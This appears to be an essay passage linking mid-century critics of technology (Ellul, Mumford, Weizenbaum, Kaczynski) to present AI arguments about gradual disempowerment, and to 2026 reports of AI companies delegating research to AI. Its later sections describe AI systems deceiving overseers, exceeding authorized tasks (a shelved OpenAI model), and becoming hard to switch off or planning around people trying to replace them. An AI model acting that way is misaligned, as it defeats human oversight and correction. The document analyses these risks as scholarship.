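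The refusals show that rivalry doesn't always remove choice, but not that a state can safely decline a technology that would let its rival defeat it. Whether a technology is that important depends partly on what else the state has. Nixon could give up germ weapons because he had nuclear ones, and Sweden could give up nuclear weapons partly because it expected another country's to protect it.

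## How these ideas reached writing about AI

Writers on AI have made arguments like Ellul's and Mumford's for half a century. Some had read the critics and acknowledged it. Others may have reached the same ideas independently, as Ellul thought inventors often do, so resemblance alone is weak evidence of influence.

### Weizenbaum and Mumford

The best-documented link between this critique and writing about AI is the friendship between Lewis Mumford and Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT. In 1966 Weizenbaum published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning a user's statements into questions. His secretary knew that it understood nothing, but when he walked in on her using it, she reacted as if he had interrupted a private conversation. Some psychiatrists also took the program seriously, which disturbed him.

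Weizenbaum set out his worries in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). Mumford read the whole manuscript, and Weizenbaum credited him with the idea that it sometimes matters when a scientist says what humanists have long been saying. The book also lists Ellul among the thinkers who had warned about science and technology. When John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, told Weizenbaum that he had learned his writing style from Mumford, Weizenbaum seemed pleased, which puzzled McCarthy.

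The critics also learned from Weizenbaum. In the preface to *Autonomous Technology*, Winner thanks him and other MIT colleagues for comments that considerably improved the later drafts. Ellul cited Weizenbaum in his last large book on technology.

Weizenbaum (1972), in *On the Impact of the Computer on Society*, had already used Mumford's phrase "the myth of the machine" to explain why people had stopped asking certain questions. Many could see that large data banks threatened them, but they asked what electronics would make the data banks safe rather than whether anyone needed them. An engineer can answer the safety question well and still leave people with a data bank they would have been better off without.

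### Programs that nobody understands

Unlike Mumford, Weizenbaum also knew how programmers worked. He contrasted programs that rest on an explicit theory with programs that merely work. Mathlab, which did applied mathematics, was the first kind. Unless it had a bug, anyone who rejected its answer was disagreeing with a particular mathematical theory and could say where that theory went wrong. The programs that selected targets in Vietnam were the second kind. Teams had extended them piecemeal for years, and by the time the armed forces relied on them, most of the original programmers had left and no small group of people understood the whole.

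Officers using the Pentagon's programs made decisions by rules that nobody could state. Nobody could safely change the rules either, because a substantial change would probably stop the program from working. When Weizenbaum's father settled arguments by telling him "it is written", Weizenbaum could at least read the text, imagine its author and disagree. He thought the Pentagon's programs had no author in that sense, so nobody took responsibility for what they produced.

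He overstated how hard such programs are to change. In the late 1990s companies and governments had to correct old software that stored years as two digits. Many of its programmers had retired, and the work cost about $100 billion in the United States alone, but very little failed on 1 January 2000. But this was a narrow correction with a deadline everybody could see. Few organizations would pay as much to find out whether their programs were using sensible rules.

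Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, raised a different objection on his blog, The Technium. Weizenbaum had written that society could have survived after the war without the computer, and that governments and businesses made it essential by embracing it uncritically. Kelly replaced the computer with the printing press in Weizenbaum's text and suggested that everything Weizenbaum said about AI might be said about printing. The comparison is a good reason not to treat dependence as a disaster in itself, since few people want to give up printing. It doesn't answer the complaint about authorless programs, because Weizenbaum could read a printed book and disagree with it.

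Rosenberg (1980), one of Weizenbaum's students, combined his argument with Winner's and Ellul's in *Incomprehensible Computer Systems*, a master's thesis that IBM helped to fund. It opens with a long quotation from Winner on how much people must take on faith. Rosenberg added that anyone who calls a system incomprehensible must say to whom. An airline's reservation system may be clear to the clerks who use it every day but baffling to the analysts who have to modify it. She also warned that tidier programming would not solve the problem, since programmers might write flawless code for a task that somebody had misunderstood, or had simplified because a computer could not handle the rest.

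Berry (2023), in *The Limits of Computation*, repeats Weizenbaum's argument almost word for word when he describes software that people introduced to support their judgment and that has become indispensable while surpassing their understanding. This description arguably fits present-day language models better than it fitted the Pentagon's programs. People wrote each line of those programs, whereas developers train a language model on examples and then have to investigate what it has learned.

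### "Someone else will"

In his 1976 book, Weizenbaum called the belief in inevitability "a powerful tranquilizer of the conscience". He was criticizing programmers who say that if they don't build a harmful system, someone else will. In the 1972 article he called this position "thoroughly immoral" and insisted that every computer scientist can and must decide what to work on.

The excuse that someone else will build a system if I don't is often correct as a prediction. Suppose a buyer wants a system for listening in on private calls, and ten programmers could each build it. If each is 80% likely to refuse and they decide independently, the chance that all ten refuse is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so the buyer will probably get the system. Weizenbaum didn't need to deny this. He thought a person should ask "what shall I be?" before asking what to do, and a programmer can't answer that question by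 looking at what the other nine do.

Refusal by Google's employees changed what the company did for several years, but it didn't stop Project Maven, in which Google's AI analysed drone footage for the Pentagon. In 2018 about 4,000 employees signed a letter against the project and some resigned. Google let the contract lapse the next year. The Pentagon carried on with other companies, and in February 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons.

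Sarasin (2022), a historian who reread the 1976 book, found it sweeping and contradictory. The 1972 article has a similar problem, since Weizenbaum wrote both that responsibility has evaporated and that computer scientists are responsible for what they build. He probably meant that people in large organizations no longer feel responsible but still are. If so, he was much closer to Mumford, who thought people could stop obeying the machine, than to Ellul.

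### From Ellul to Kaczynski

Theodore Kaczynski, a former mathematics professor, killed three people and wounded many others with bombs over seventeen years. In September 1995 the *Washington Post* published his manifesto, *Industrial Society and Its Future*, after he promised to stop the bombings if it appeared. He had read Ellul's *The Technological Society* in the early 1970s, and later recalled his delight at finding an author who said what he already thought. The political theorist Sean Fleming has traced the manifesto's main ideas to Ellul, the zoologist Desmond Morris and the psychologist Martin Seligman. If Kaczynski's recollection is accurate, though, Ellul's book may have confirmed some of his views rather than supplied them.

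In the passage that later became famous among computer scientists, Kaczynski begins by supposing that they succeed in building machines that do everything better than people. He thought people might drift into depending on these machines, and his account of how this could happen partly follows Ellul. He did not expect people to hand over power deliberately, or the machines to seize it.

| Step in Kaczynski's passage | Nearest idea in Ellul |
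|---|---|
| Machines become better than people at everything | None. In 1977 Ellul still thought that only people could make sense of the data computers collected |
| People let machines decide more and more, because the results are better | Automatism: the more efficient method selects itself |
| The decisions that keep society running become too complex for people to make | Self-augmentation: techniques cause problems that only further techniques can solve |
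| People can't turn the machines off, because doing so "would amount to suicide" | Techniques depend on one another, and whoever adopts them submits for good |

Kaczynski's argument is clearer than most of Ellul's because he explains what people do at each step and why. But it has the same problem with efficiency as Ellul's, since people who disagree about what counts as a better result will not all want to hand over the same decisions. In the last step, he also confuses stopping everything at once with changing it gradually. Britain could not have turned off its gas overnight in 1967, yet it replaced the whole supply within ten years. Kaczynski could answer that British engineers understood gas, whereas nobody in his example understands the machines well enough to design a replacement. His conclusion therefore depends on people losing that ability before they notice the danger.

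Kaczynski also considered what would happen if people kept control of the machines. A small elite would then run the large systems and no longer need anyone else's work. A ruthless elite might kill the rest of humanity, while a kind one would keep everybody comfortable, find them hobbies and give "treatment" to the dissatisfied. The comfortable version resembles Mumford's bribe, and the treatment resembles Ellul's account of psychological techniques for adapting people to their conditions. But the idea of an elite in control conflicts with Ellul's view that the people at the top had lost control too.

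Kaczynski differed most seriously from Ellul on what to do. Ellul had acknowledged that techniques can disappear when a civilization collapses. Kaczynski made the same point about Roman aqueducts and roads, and concluded that revolutionaries should bring about a collapse. He wanted them to attack the industrial system in every country at once, because he accepted that if one country gave up technology on its own, it might leave the world to dictators.

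Ellul rejected violence. In *Violence* (1969), he argued that people who start using it cannot get away from it, and he thought the same of technique. In *Anarchy and Christianity*, he wrote that the anarchism he supported meant, first of all, an absolute rejection of violence. He died in May 1994, more than a year before the manifesto appeared.

### Kurzweil and Joy

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who looked forward to people merging with their machines, quoted Kaczynski's passage in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). Bill Joy, a founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, wrote in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000) that readers of the book did not learn who had written the passage until they turned the page. One of Kaczynski's bombs had gravely injured a friend of Joy's. Joy considered Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane, but he found some merit in the reasoning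 and felt he had to confront it.

Joy showed Kaczynski's passage to friends, along with one by the roboticist Hans Moravec. Moravec expected robot-run industries to compete for matter, energy and space until prices rose beyond what people could pay. He compared humans to the South American marsupials that died out after better-adapted mammals arrived from the north. Kaczynski described people giving way to machines because the machines made better decisions, without any threat from a rival, but in Moravec's account machines could displace even people who had never trusted them with anything. Moravec allowed that governments could tax the robots' output and support people on it, perhaps for a long time, so his argument holds fully only in a completely free market.

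The computer designer Danny Hillis told Joy that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. He meant this as reassurance, but Kaczynski's argument depends on the same prediction.

Joy worried most about robots, engineered organisms and microscopic machines that could copy themselves, and about individuals who might use them to kill on a vast scale. He wrote that a bomb explodes only once, "but one bot can become many". Ellul seems to have had little, if any, influence on this part of the essay, since he thought of technique as the work of large organizations, whereas Joy feared what a single person could do without one.

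Joy proposed that researchers give up work on the most dangerous of these technologies. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) replied that their development was inevitable and recommended ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. Weizenbaum's objection applies here, because guidelines for a technology do not cover whether to build it.

### Recent papers

Allan Dafoe, who proposed the theory of selection among states, later founded a research centre on AI governance in Oxford, so at least one person brought the older debate about determinism into the new field. Writers on AI could also find similar ideas elsewhere. Dan Hendrycks's *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) builds on the biologist Richard Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. A writer who applies those conditions to competing companies could arrive at something like Ellul's dilemma without having read Ellul.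 The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sketched a slow loss of human influence in *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), and Jan Kulveit and colleagues later described one in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025).

Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, takes the idea from Kulveit and his colleagues but assumes that the AI acts in humanity's best interests. He compares people to adults whom a court has placed under guardianship. He argues that once AI makes better decisions than people do, it becomes illogical for them to decide for themselves. This argument closely resembles Ellul's claim that preferring the better method is like judging 4 greater than 3. It also conflicts with Krook's own premise that no reward can make up for losing one's autonomy, since anyone who accepts that premise has a strong reason to keep making their own decisions, even bad ones.

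Other authors draw on the older critics by name. The historian G. Pascal Zachary, writing in Technology and Society in May 2026, complains that American public figures describe AI as a force that acts on people from outside, and recommends going back to Winner. His main example is an October 2025 video in which Senator Bernie Sanders warned that AI could wipe out the working class. But Sanders also blamed a small number of billionaires and proposed a 32-hour work week with no loss of pay. He believes AI will change society, which is compatible with believing that voters can decide how.

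Brosnahan (2025), in *Totalitarian Technics*, applies Mumford's ideas to AI scribes, which record and summarize conversations between doctors and patients. He combines them with the work of the psychiatrist Iain McGilchrist, who links the brain's left hemisphere to narrow, analytical attention and the right to broader attention. Brosnahan argues that scribes favour whatever is easy to record and classify, and that doctors who rely on them may become operators of a larger machine.

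Brosnahan's argument is conceptual, and he offers no measurements. In a randomized trial of 238 doctors at UCLA, one AI scribe cut the time they spent writing notes by about a tenth, while another made no clear difference. If a scribe saves a doctor two minutes on each of 20 appointments, she could give every patient two more minutes, or her clinic could use the 40 minutes for two extra appointments. Brosnahan recognizes that much depends on this choice, yet he also writes that technology has an intrinsic tendency towards total control. Mumford's distinction between democratic and authoritarian technics supports the first claim but not the second. The same scribe could belong to either kind, depending on whether the doctor or the clinic's managers set the schedule.

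## How closely the critics anticipate the argument about delegating to AI

A clinic that lets an AI scribe write its notes has handed over a task, but its doctors still decide what to prescribe. According to the delegation argument, competition will push firms and states to hand over decisions as well, until people can no longer take them back. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the fullest account of this process in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that firms and governments following their ordinary incentives would be enough to cause it, without a sudden leap in AI's abilities or a plot by AI systems. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, had already described how competition would also select among the AI systems themselves.

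### The argument in five premises

Together the two papers support an argument with five premises:

1. A firm or state gains an advantage when it lets AI make decisions that people used to make.
2. Rivals that keep people in charge fall behind.
3. They then copy the leaders or disappear.
4. Institutions that no longer need people's work, taxes or obedience stop serving people's interests.
5. By that time people can't recover control.

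Hendrycks illustrates how a company might give up control to an AI without anyone deciding to. At first its staff check everything the AI produces. Months go by without a correction, so managers drop the checks to save money. Later they find it quicker to give the AI a general goal, such as planning the next marketing campaign, than to write detailed instructions. The AI then gets a bank account and the power to hire and fire so that it can pursue the goal.

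Managers would have a clear financial reason to drop the checks. Suppose a human review costs £5 and the AI makes one serious mistake in every 1,000 decisions. Reviewing every decision saves the company money only if a mistake costs it more than £5,000. If a better AI makes one mistake in 10,000, that threshold rises to £50,000. A company that loses only £20,000 from each mistake will then stop checking, even if the same mistake costs its customers another £180,000. Each review would have prevented £20 of harm on average, but only £2 of that harm would have fallen on the company.

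Each premise has a counterpart in the older debate, though some are much closer than others.

| Premise | Nearest earlier idea | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Delegating gives an advantage | Ellul's automatism | Partial, since automatism needs no rival |
| Those who keep people in charge fall behind | Ellul's dilemma of the technically equipped rival | Very close |
| They copy or disappear | Dafoe's selection among states | Very close, but Dafoe wrote in 2015 |
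| Institutions stop needing people | Mumford on automatic machines | Partial, and Marcuse expected nearly the opposite |
| People can't recover control | Ellul on permanent submission, Winner on dependence | Close on the cost of leaving, but neither expected machines to resist |

### Rivalry and the measure of efficiency

Automatism is a weak part of Ellul's theory because measurement alone can't rank methods that are good at different things. Rivalry partly solves this problem. A bank could judge a way of deciding on loans by its profits, speed or fairness, and its directors might care most about fairness. But if other banks use AI to answer applicants within a minute and customers leave for them, speed matters whatever the directors prefer. The delegation argument therefore depends on Ellul's dilemma of the technically equipped rival much more than on automatism.

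Kulveit and colleagues openly took this part of their argument from the older debate. They cite Dafoe's work on competition between states and quote a 2024 article on the same subject, in which MacInnes and colleagues argue that "under competitive conditions, what is effective becomes mandatory". That claim closely resembles Ellul's position in 1954.

The argument also has the same limits as Ellul's dilemma. A firm with a patent or loyal customers can keep people in charge and accept a lower profit, and governments can change which practices help a firm compete. Since 2018, EU law has let people ask for a person to review many fully automated decisions about them, such as a refusal of credit. Every lender in the EU bears the cost, so none loses customers to another by providing the review.

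Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps. The more money a rule costs firms, the harder they will try to get round it. If one country gives up AI's economic benefits while others don't, the most powerful economies may also end up being those where people have lost the most influence. This is a good reason to want international rules, but it doesn't show that national ones fail, since some firms, such as Europe's lenders, compete mainly with one another.

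Hendrycks's account of selection among AI systems has no real counterpart in Ellul or Mumford. If one company tells its AI never to break the law and another tells its AI not to get caught breaking it, the second AI has more options, so Hendrycks expects it to earn more and other companies to copy it. Managers can also easily switch off an AI that does one small job, but will hesitate to switch off one that runs the payroll. After many such decisions, the AI systems still running will tend to be the ones that are hard to remove.

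Selection can also work in people's favour. Breeders made dogs tamer than wolves by keeping the animals they liked, and few companies want an AI that disobeys them. Hendrycks would answer that buyers can select only for what they notice, so an AI that only seems useful may spread as fast as one that is useful.

Hendrycks calls the traits he expects "selfishness", which he defines as broadly as Ellul defined technique. An AI that takes over a task and leaves someone jobless often counts as selfish, whatever it intends. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which he wrote with two colleagues, also counts an AI that helps people build cleverer successors that they understand less well. This definition is broad enough to include the power loom. It is much easier to show that AI will be selfish in this sense than that it will deceive people or resist being switched off, and most of the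 danger comes from deception and resistance.

### When institutions need fewer people

The most original part of the argument is the premise that institutions will stop serving people once they no longer need them. Kulveit and colleagues observe that about 60% of American output has gone to workers for over a century, and that consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Governments need citizens as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. In their view, this dependence has done more than voting to make economies and states serve ordinary people, and nobody notices it because it has always been there.

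British coal miners had this kind of leverage and then lost it. Coal produced most of the country's electricity in the winter of 1973–74, when the miners refused overtime and then voted to strike. The government put industry on a three-day week, called an election and lost office. By 1984 another government had built up coal stocks and arranged to burn more oil, and it outlasted a strike of almost a year. The miners could still vote, but the country could manage without their work.

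Soldiers have a similar power, because a government can't put down a revolt if they refuse to fire. In Petrograd in 1917, troops who had fired on a crowd one day mutinied the next, and the tsar abdicated within the week. Mumford recognized the importance of this power when he wrote that automatic machines had freed the megamachine from people who might disobey. But he thought the megamachine still needed people's consent and had to bribe them with goods to get it. In the delegation argument, the people who run the economy and the state eventually have no reason to offer that bribe.

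Marcuse was much more optimistic about the same prospect. He hoped that full automation would lead people out of capitalism, because nobody could exploit workers if nobody had to work. He assumed that people would still be able to claim a share of what the machines made, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt.

Kulveit and colleagues object to the obvious remedy, in which the government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, because people would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Suppose tax on wages brings in £90 billion a year and tax on AI companies £10 billion. If the companies' payments rise to £910 billion and wages stay the same, nobody has become poorer, but the workers' share of the revenue has fallen from 90% to 9%. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to states funded by oil, which can buy the loyalty of the army and the rich and often give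 less attention to everybody else.

Oil has not had this effect everywhere. Norway was already a democracy when companies found oil off its coast in 1969. It put most of the state's oil revenue into a public fund and has stayed a democracy. Pensioners don't fit the argument well either, since governments court them for their votes even though they no longer work. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that Norway still needs its people's work, and that pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old themselves. No country has yet tried to run its economy and its army without people, so neither example settles the matter. But they do suggest that the institutions a country has before it stops needing its workers make a large difference.

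### Taking control back

Ellul and Winner both explained why a technique is hard to give up. Kulveit and colleagues add that people may lose the necessary skills before AI replaces them. If students expect AI to do most accounting in ten years, fewer will train as accountants now, and fewer people will be able to check the AI's accounts later. Krook expects institutions to resist human decisions once machines make the important ones. For example, an insurer might charge a hospital more if its doctors often overruled the hospital's AI.

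In March 2019 hackers disabled the computers of Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium company with about 35,000 employees. Staff kept many of its plants going by hand, partly with the help of retired workers who remembered the older methods. The company could regain control because those workers were still alive and willing to come in, and this would have been much harder at a company whose last manual operators had retired forty years before.

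The critics did not consider that a technology might try to stop people from giving it up, and Ellul denied that technique had any intentions. Hendrycks contrasts AI with a nuclear accident, in which radiation may spread but doesn't try to spread or plan around the people containing it. A capable AI with aims of its own might do both, and the gradual methods by which Britain replaced its gas supply would then be of little use, because the AI could see what the engineers were doing and respond.

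This possibility is essential to Hendrycks's argument but not to the others. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, people can lose their influence even if every AI does what its user asks. Krook assumes that the AI is benevolent. These two versions are the closest to Ellul, and they share a problem with his laws of technical progress, which is that nobody can show in advance that a loss will be permanent. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people gradually lose power. An interruption would give people a chance to change course.

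### Motives other than rivalry

Competition drives the delegation argument, while most of the older critics gave more weight to dependence, power, comfort or a belief in efficiency.

The difference affects the remedy. An agreement among rivals would be enough if rivalry were the only cause, but Kulveit and colleagues list other reasons for governments to delegate, and some would remain under any treaty. AI officials, as long as someone can control them, would not take bribes, build up a following or refuse orders out of conscience. That would appeal to any ruler who wanted orders passed down unaltered, as Mumford's pharaohs did.

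Individuals also delegate because it is convenient. Benzinga's *Anthropic’s Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026) describes a study of roughly 250,000 conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI. In more than half of them, people handed over tasks with real consequences. Some were doubtless trying to keep up with colleagues, but wanting a difficult job done is reason enough to delegate it. The older critics' accounts of belief and comfort therefore still help explain delegation that competition doesn't.

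### What AI companies have handed over

The delegation argument is most likely to prove true at AI companies, because they understand the technology better than anyone else, compete fiercely, and face few laws restricting how they organize their own research.

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised the work, and the estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, OpenAI (November 2026) estimated that its agents had completed without help 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve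 models.

By contrast, Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reported that, by Google DeepMind's figures, AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

These percentages measure different things, so they can't show which company has delegated most. Finishing a task is also different from deciding to do it, and someone at OpenAI chose each task before an agent attempted it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 programming sessions, found that people typically made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. Their position is roughly that of a client who has hired a builder and given up a good deal of control, but can still cancel the work.

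Researchers may also be starting to delegate the choice of what to do next. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal test in which Claude chose the next step at difficult points in real research projects. Its choice held up against the researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% of the time in April 2026. If researchers come to expect Claude's suggestion to be better, they have less reason to make their own, which is the process that Krook and Kaczynski both described.

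There is less evidence that delegating gives a company a decisive advantage. Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that AI made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Google DeepMind had seen no significant speed-up by October, but its model Gemini 4 Argon still scored above the company's own trend. Google DeepMind credited this to more computing power and investment, so a rich company could keep up by other means. In late November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior Google DeepMind executive, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026).

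Outside the AI companies, the benefits can fail to reach customers. Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026) summarizes a study of more than 700 software firms, in which agents greatly increased the amount of code but not how much software the firms shipped. *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code*, a French article that seems to describe the same study, attributes this to human code review. Reviews took 49% longer, and requests for them nearly doubled.

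This counts against the premise that delegating brings an advantage, at least for firms that delegate only the writing. But it also explains why they might delegate the reviewing next. Suppose a program takes eight days to write and two to review. If agents cut the writing to one day and the review takes 49% longer, the time saved by dropping the review rises from a fifth of the total to about three-quarters. Each task that AI speeds up makes the remaining human step a larger share of the total time, which increases the pressure to remove it. Ellul did not describe this pressure but would have recognized it.

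### What AI companies have held back

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Reuters (September 2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, wrote that the model had not met the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks.

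OpenAI's decision to withhold a model from the public shows that a leading company can hold back a finished product in the middle of a race. It was a smaller refusal than the cancellation of the American supersonic airliner, since OpenAI announced a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to withhold the model, because customers don't want an AI that misleads them, and it did not give up using AI in its own research.

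The companies' safety policies allow for competitors' behaviour much as Ellul would have expected. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company relax its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly announce the change to its safeguards, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall danger. Anthropic had promised to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models. In February 2026 it replaced that promise with commitments that depend partly on what its rivals do, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

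These clauses are good evidence that the companies believe they would fall behind, but weaker evidence that they actually would, since nobody has tested it by pausing for long.

Anthropic and OpenAI would both accept limits that also applied to their rivals. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* quotes Anthropic's view that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause the most advanced AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants governments to be able to block the release of unsafe models, Public TV reported in June 2026. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that companies agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise the limit only when they can show adequate safeguards. In The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026), they say they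 would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

An agreement of this kind requires something that every company can measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. A company could then build a more capable agent while staying under the limit. As with Ellul's "one best way", somebody has to choose the measure, and that choice affects what engineers build.

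Even if AI's ability could be measured perfectly, limiting it would not address much of the delegation argument, because people could still choose how many decisions to hand to AI. The process Kulveit and colleagues describe requires only AI that is somewhat better or cheaper than the people it replaces, and a company could hand its hiring, lending and purchasing to a model well below any limit that Altman and Brockman have in mind. To slow that process, governments would also have to specify which decisions a person must make, as the EU has begun to do for credit.

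### Two forecasts

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), the founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, think nobody can control the outcome. *The future of AI is already written* compares humanity to a stream running down into a valley, which barriers can only delay. They argue that firms that replace workers altogether will beat firms that use AI to assist them, because workers with AI tools can clean only the rooms they are in, whereas a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody present.

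Much of their evidence would have been familiar to Ellul. They point to simultaneous inventions, including the telephone, the jet engine and the modern way of smelting aluminium, which Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult each discovered in 1886. They note that the Aztecs and the Spanish, without contact, had both developed irrigation, street grids, tax officials and standing armies. They conclude that "there is often only one efficient method" of solving a society's problems, which is close to Ellul's idea of the one best way.

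The Americas also provide counterexamples. Mesoamericans put wheels on small clay figures but never built carts, and the Inca governed perhaps ten million people without a conventional script, keeping accounts on knotted cords. A defender could reply, probably rightly, that carts were of little use without horses or oxen to pull them, but in that case the best method depends on circumstances, some of which people can change.

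Barnett and colleagues have a better answer to past refusals of technology. They argue that countries could restrict nuclear power because coal and gas do the same job, and could forgo human cloning because it would take decades to bring any advantage, but that technologies offering quick, overwhelming gains are harder to refuse. The history of refusals gives this some support, although several countries that could have built nuclear weapons chose not to. The figures from 2026 don't settle whether delegating to AI offers such gains.

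In Barnett and colleagues' example, the cleaning robots also take over work rather than authority, since the building's owner still decides which rooms to clean. Full automation could leave a few people firmly in charge, so it doesn't imply that AI will make the decisions, though the cleaners would lose their leverage either way. Barnett and colleagues welcome full automation because they expect medical cures and great wealth, but they say little about who could claim a share.

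Delaying a technology may be worthwhile even if people cannot prevent it. Luke Drago, a co-founder of Workshop Labs, argues in reply to the Mechanize essay that people can influence which technologies come first. Kulveit, in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, similarly describes a race between people who build tools for coordination and people who try to make human labour worthless. He suspects that those who have staked careers and fortunes on automation "will work really hard to not see the choice". Weizenbaum said much the same of programmers. But these motives do not affect the strength of the case for inevitability.

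Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject technological determinism in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did. Factories gained little from electric motors for nearly forty years after Thomas Edison's first central power station, until owners redesigned whole buildings around the motors. Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. A widely used tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests, then missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doesn't help a doctor who has yet to identify the sepsis.

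Narayanan and Kapoor concede an important part of the delegation argument. If a person has to approve every action an AI takes, they write, either the person will start approving actions without checking them or a less safe competitor will win. But they think people can keep control in other ways, such as auditing a system before use, limiting what it has access to, and stopping it automatically when something goes wrong. American stock exchanges already use automatic stops. On 6 May 2010, with computers doing much of the trading, the Dow Jones index fell about 9% below the previous day's close and recovered most of the loss within the hour. Regulators then let computers continue making individual trades but had the exchanges halt trading in any share whose price moved too fast. The rule applies to every trader, so obeying it puts nobody at a disadvantage.

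Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that regulation has ended many races to the bottom, as it did with steamboats. Among companies developing self-driving cars, Waymo was cautious and did well, while Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and closed. This is good evidence that competition doesn't always reward the least careful firm. But regulation made it safer to delegate the driving without keeping people at the wheel, since Waymo's cars have no driver, so the example addresses concerns about accidents better than concerns about who decides. Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for social media, where harm is hard to trace to a product and regulators have been slow.

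AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast of slow adoption and their view that control is enough even if the AI has the wrong aims. Anthropic's rise from under 1% to 26% in six months supports the objection to slow adoption, at least inside an AI company. Hospitals and courts have more to lose from a mistake and may well take as long as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. Their remedies also require governments to act. They discuss why governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience in a May 2026 follow-up, Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*

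Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their essay. They point out that states raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations, because an accident at a power station mostly harms the country that built it. The same reasoning suggests that a government could require its hospitals to keep people in charge while rivalry with other states pushed its army to put AI in charge.
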